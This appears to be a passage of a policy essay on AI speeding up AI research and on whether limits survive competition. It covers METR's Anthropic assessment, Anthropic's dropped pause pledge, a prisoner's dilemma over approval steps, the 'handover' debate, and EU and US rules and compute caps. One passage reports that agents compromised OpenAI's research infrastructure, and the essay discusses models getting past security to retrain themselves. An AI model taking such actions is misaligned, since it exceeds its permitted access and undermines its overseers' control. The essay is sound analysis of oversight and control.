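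In November, OpenAI published a second report under the same main title. Working without help, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

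A 46% success rate covers only the tasks researchers choose to hand over, so it doesn't measure the share of research that AI does. Research steps also depend on one another. If a project needed five such tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, agents would complete all five without help only 2% of the time. At 79% per task, that would rise to 31%. People who fix failed steps therefore still contribute a great deal, but their contribution could shrink quickly because small gains at each step multiply.

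The figures also do not show improvement without added resources. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal. OpenAI cautions that the overall pace of research will probably grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments.

### Anthropic's faster progress

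The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI development comes from an outside investigation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

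The main measurement comes from an internal index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

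METR also reports that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make major advances in the core parts of training a model, although some researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might. The evidence therefore suggests that people and AI together can do research faster, but not that AI can do it without people.

Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since details of a successful research method would help competitors. But the redactions cover estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. However, METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence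 and whether METR's findings depended on it.

The tests may also mislead, because Anthropic's best models now get nearly everything right on some of them and well-specified tasks may not represent research as a whole. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), another METR study from the same month, finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Analysts who see only public models can also miss some of the change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that including internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. "RSI" stands for *recursive self-improvement*, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

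Doubling the rate of AI progress may require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally to growth and only algorithms have sped up, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the total rate. If better algorithms depend equally on researchers' labour and on experiments, tripling algorithmic progress with the same experiments takes nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, gives a range of four to nine times. She raises it to perhaps ten because researchers have already used up the easier ideas.

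Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. This is strikingly close to Cotra's result, but it is weak evidence because self-reports can be wrong. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Cotra's result also depends heavily on its starting value. With METR's figure of 1.4 instead of 2, the same steps give only about three times as much labour.

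The investigation gives some evidence on the dispute over computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now considers the first stage much stronger than he had thought and the other two slightly stronger, but he has not given a new estimate of *r*.

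Computing power matters most at the second stage. Progress doubled while training compute kept growing at its old rate. Davidson takes this as evidence against the most extreme view of the bottleneck, that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. The more moderate view, that scarce computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace, remains untested because progress has only doubled. Some algorithms may also show their value only in larger training runs, in which case research on fixed hardware would miss them. Davidson therefore calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

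Some analysts expect AI to automate AI research soon. METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers this finding significant despite the uncertainties. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and quotes a forecast by the writer Benjamin Todd that AI research at Anthropic may be close to full automation by the end of 2027. These forecasts extend a trend about a year long, and analysts disagree about how steep it is. But the sceptics' record is no better. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% in 2026.

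### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, rather than faster growth in computing power or other resources.

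In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

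On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on anything it had seen in current ones. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, according to a document dated one day earlier, the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

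A threshold based partly on expectations suits preset limits better than one that requires proof, because new safeguards take time to build and will be late if work on them starts only after progress has doubled. But outsiders can't check an expectation, especially when the company has redacted the forecasts behind it. A company preparing to sell shares may also gain from telling investors that its research is accelerating, although it may fear that saying so will invite regulation.

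### Which readings of the claim are now false

The claim is false if it means that a person must devise each improvement, because the Darwin Gödel Machine found better tools for itself and AlphaEvolve found a faster way to train the models it runs on. It is also false if it means that improvement always needs new resources, since the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score with the same language model. Nobody has shown that such gains can continue for long on fixed hardware, and the estimates of *r* leave open whether they can.

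AI still cannot build a more capable leading model independently, if "independently" means without any human labour. OpenAI and Anthropic both still need people for at least part of that work, though people do less of it than they did a year ago. This is the state of the technology in late 2026, and it gives no reason to think that people will always be needed. The companies are also trying to change it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's original prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan, because the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

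In none of these experiments or company reports did a model retrain itself or build a successor against its developer's wishes. But in July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the kind of system an agent would need for unauthorised retraining. OpenAI shut down part of that system and paused some of its training for two weeks, which shows that people could still intervene. The security around the models is therefore at least part of what prevents unauthorised self-improvement, and a more capable model may be better at getting past it.

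The readings that remain true give little support to the third claim's conclusion that preset limits are safe. A limit designed for a weaker agent can fail against a stronger one, whether AI or people improved it and whether or not anyone gave permission. The speed of improvement matters more than either of these. If the pace of progress has doubled, a firm that reviews its agents' limits once a year now faces as much improvement between reviews as it used to see in two years.

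## Pledges and laws: whether limits survive competition

A limit no longer protects anyone once the firm removes it, even if it has kept pace with the agent's abilities. A firm may have good reason to remove it, because an approval step takes time and a rival without one can deliver sooner. The competition that is said to make full automation inevitable can therefore also lead firms to drop the limits that are supposed to make it safe.

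### Two firms and an approval step

Suppose two firms sell the same service, and their AI agents wait for a person's approval before doing anything costly. While both firms keep this step, each earns $10 million a year. A firm that removes it works faster and, if its rival is still slow, takes $6 million of business from that rival. It also has more accidents, which cost it an average of $2 million a year. In millions of dollars, the firms earn:

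| | B keeps the step | B removes it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the step | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 14 |
| A removes it | A 14, B 4 | A 8, B 8 |

Removing the step raises A's earnings from $10 million to $14 million if B keeps its own, and from $4 million to $8 million if B removes it. A gains $4 million either way, and so does B. Both therefore remove the step and earn $8 million each, though each would earn $10 million if both kept it. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Trust does not solve it, because a firm that is certain its rival will keep the step still gains by removing its own.

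A penalty changes the result if its expected cost is more than $4 million. If a regulator catches one violation in four, the fine has to exceed $16 million.

Liability can work too. Suppose the accidents also cost outsiders an average of $5 million a year. A firm that has to pay for this harm would lose $1 million a year by removing the step (6 − 2 − 5), so it keeps the step. But if the $5 million comes from a 1% chance each year of a $500 million disaster, and the firm has only $100 million, its expected bill is $1 million a year and it still gains by removing the step. Liability is therefore weakest against rare, very large accidents, unless the law also makes firms buy insurance.

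The firms could also agree that each will keep the step as long as the other does. A firm that cheats gains $4 million a year until the other finds out and removes its step too, after which both earn $8 million a year instead of $10 million. If inspectors discover the cheating after three months, the firm has gained $1 million, which it loses over the next six months. If they take two years, it has gained $8 million and needs four years to lose it, by which time it may have won the market for good. Checks therefore have to be faster when AI improves faster. The agreement must also include every serious rival, and antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to.

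Some limits need no enforcement. If customers valued the approval step and a firm gained only $1 million of business by dropping it, the resulting accidents would cost the firm more than it gained.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of capability and it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The pledge applied, in effect, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem", in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused and others carried on. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore gave up the pledge because it expected to be overtaken during a pause.

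Competition was only part of the explanation. In an accompanying post, Anthropic says that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Anthropic also doubted that any company could achieve the strictest safeguards alone. A company with no rivals would have had these problems too. Still, Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

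Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can show its own risks are contained, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous case. In the example, Anthropic promises to keep the step if B keeps it, but makes no promise if B does not.

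Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders consider this a broken commitment. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be a living document. If so, the pledge resembled a spending cap that the spender can raise. It still had effects. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy. The parts that were easy to keep survived, as the example would predict.

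Anthropic has since delayed a model without a pledge that clearly required it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in the first stage of training the company's next model, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays do set the company back, but only slightly, and a company that leads the field can wait more easily than one that is behind.

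### A limit that cost Anthropic a customer

Keeping another limit did Anthropic much more harm. According to ASIS's *DOD Disavows Premier Partner, Anthropic*, the company signed a contract with the US Defense Department in 2024 and renewed it in 2025 on two conditions: no fully autonomous lethal weapons and no mass surveillance of Americans. The department asked AI companies for unrestricted access in January 2026, as Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon* recounts, and Anthropic refused.

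The government responded on 27 February and 3 March by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordering federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banning defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an opinion piece, says that other companies, notably OpenAI, quickly offered to do what Anthropic would not. But Altman said at the time that OpenAI's agreement contained similar prohibitions, so it is not clear that a rival won the business by dropping the limits, as in the two-firm example.

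In late August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, Fortune reports. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the official record justifying the measures "slim". The decision protected Anthropic's right to set conditions. But Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* notes that the ruling did not oblige the Pentagon to keep using Anthropic's products, and that the Pentagon planned to finish phasing them out by 30 September.

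In the two-firm example, a government would penalise the firm that removes a limit, but here the government penalised the firm that kept one. Laws therefore reliably protect a limit from competition only if the government wants that limit or the courts can hold the government to it.

Anthropic's limit on weapons may not be permanent either. In February, Amodei told CBS that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*).

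### The November dispute over a "handover"

In late 2026 AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should hand major decisions to AI, and whether they will do so regardless. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry had silently accepted that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." Ball urged his listeners to reject this view. He published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus*, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI.

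In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that an unnamed employee of a large AI laboratory told her nobody could now stop superintelligence. He said he saw no alternative to AI ruling humanity, though he did not prefer this outcome. His remark shows that some people building AI believe this, but it is not evidence that they are right.

On 25 November Mills reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should hand authority to superintelligent systems in many cases. She quoted an earlier interview in which Amodei said that, where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they made them less well.

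Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposed letting AI govern, but thought it clearly desirable in many cases for AI to carry out whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would slow or stop some uses, such as automation that threatened severe job disruption or AI building its successors without adequate supervision.

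His distinction is clear for a parliament and a taxi, but less clear for the work in between. An AI system that processes welfare claims is doing a task, but it also decides who gets money. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could lose influence over government by handing over one task after another, without anyone deciding to let AI govern.

Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" on 18 November. Four days later, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that treating superintelligence as inevitable was "lazy thinking", according to IANS's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026). But Wang also found it hard to imagine people controlling unconstrained recursive self-improvement, according to Giella's *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026).

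These positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Microsoft is drafting a code that would forbid its systems from resisting shutdown or avoiding oversight, according to *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (EconoTimes, 2026).

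The leaders may all be sincere, but their sincerity is weak evidence of what their companies will do. Both firms in the example also sincerely prefer that everyone keep the approval step. Altman touched on this problem when he asked how to prevent a handover given all the pressure and what other companies might try, according to a report in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA (Syzov, 2026).

On 30 November Amodei and Altman both called for limits on AI itself. Amodei wanted a "speed limit" on development, while Altman wanted to limit how smart superintelligence can get relative to people. Altman's limit could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. Neither man can impose such a limit on the other's company, so they would need a law, or an agreement under which each could check the other's compliance.

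### What current laws and bills require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the clearest legal duty to keep people in control. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing. Developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too much), override an output and stop the system. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

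The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

Koulu warned in *Human Control over Automation* (2020), before the EU AI Act existed, that EU policy relied on human oversight despite extensive research on its shortcomings. She argued that a legal strategy built on false beliefs about human control may fail to protect the people whom automated decisions affect. Article 14 of the Act partly addresses her concern by naming automation bias, but it sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A firm could therefore meet the duty by providing a well-designed stop button, even if its reviewer never pressed it.

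The United States relies on a looser arrangement. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice. In November, The Information reported that the government was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, companies can't reliably plan around the limits, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply them equally to rivals.

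Members of Congress have proposed three main alternatives, which the AI policy publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Measure | What it restricts | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems that people cannot effectively oversee | Usually the developer first, then national authorities | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
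| US framework | Nothing formally; it asks for access before release | Federal officials | No stated penalty, but officials have used export controls |
| FRONTIER Act | Dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards | The new regulator | The government can block the model |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model without approval | The new regulator | The government can refuse approval or block the model |
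| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Dangerous models and, if the government chooses, the speed of capability growth | The new regulator, with evaluators inside companies | The government can block the model, and developers are liable for its unintended actions against third parties |

The MONITOR Act would help most with a race to release, because no company could gain customers by skipping approval. But approval before release does not by itself restrain a company that uses a model only internally, where AI now speeds up research. Evaluators inside the companies, as in the SAFE AI draft, would have a better chance of noticing internal use. The draft also adds liability for harm to outsiders, the cost that the two firms in the example ignored. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time at the current pace of AI progress. None of the three proposals is law, and each would need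 the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Caps on computing power

Aguirre proposes limiting computation, which is much easier to measure than danger. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* sets out a cap on the total computation that goes into any AI output, including training, starting at 10^27 arithmetic operations. A second cap limits how fast a system may run, starting at 10^20 operations a second. By the brain estimates Restrepo uses, that speed is still equivalent to 100 to 100,000 brains, so the speed cap would restrain a runaway superintelligence more than it would protect jobs.

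Much of the enforcement would be built into the chips. Chips could be built to connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster, or to stop after a set amount of computing until they received a new licence. Only a few companies make the specialised hardware, so inspectors would have few places to check. Developers of systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous would also be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or controllable.

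In the two-firm example, an agreement fails if cheating goes undetected for too long. A large cluster of chips is far easier to detect than a missing approval step, so the proposal can be enforced more credibly than a promise to be careful, though it still faces serious objections.

Limits on AI would mean giving up what larger models could do. Altman says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and cites treatments for disease and defence against cyberattacks. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, replies that powerful but more limited tools could provide such benefits. These tools could provide some of the benefits, but nobody knows how much society would lose.

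Better algorithms also weaken the cap. If each year they halved the computing needed for a given ability, after three years regulators would have to cut the cap to an eighth, about 1.25 × 10^26 operations, to keep that ability out of reach. As hardware improved, the rules would also apply to smaller and smaller clusters. Aguirre concedes both points, and that computing power might eventually become a poor measure, so he treats the caps as a way to gain time.

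Foreign rivals are a harder problem. Aguirre says that at least the United States and China must each decide not to build superintelligence before an international agreement can work. The chip controls could not bring about that decision, but they could then help each country check on the other. A country that made its own advanced chips could also leave the controls out.

Finally, whoever issues the licences could switch off other people's AI. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objects more generally to the idea that safety requires an extreme concentration of power. Meta would profit from fewer restrictions, but the concern is reasonable, especially after a court found that the American government had illegally punished an AI company. Aguirre proposes to monitor only how much computing people use, not their data or models. That protects privacy, but the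 issuer could still refuse a licence. Requiring several independent bodies to agree before withholding one would reduce the danger but slow enforcement.

### What would make limits last

The market access rule for brokers has lasted since 2010 despite intense competition for speed. It applies to every American broker, so none can win customers by offering unchecked access, and an outside regulator can fine those that try. Brokers also benefit directly, since a working cap can protect them from losses like Knight Capital's. A limit on AI is most likely to last if it shares these features. Anthropic's pledge to pause bound only one company, which could rewrite it, and it would have been hardest to keep when a pause was most needed.

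An international limit would need more, because no regulator stands above governments. Each government would need to detect a breach before a rival gained a decisive lead, and to believe that it was better off with the limit than in an open race. Caps on computing power may make early detection possible for some years. Whether governments prefer the limit depends on how dangerous they think the race is, which can change after an election or an accident.

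If such limits held, they would not immediately refute strong inevitability, because its defenders could call any cap a delay. The evidence against their view would grow if countries kept the cap for generations despite standing to profit greatly from breaking it. Weak inevitability would be consistent even with that, since it allows that many actors together could put a lasting stop to full automation.

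Most of the measures would not prevent full automation anyway. A self-driving taxi could comply with Aguirre's caps, and a model that passed a federal review could still replace every employee in an office. Article 14 comes closer because it requires that someone be able to oversee high-risk systems, but that person may have very little to do. To keep people necessary, a law would have to reserve particular decisions or jobs for them, as countries do when they require a human judge to pass sentence.
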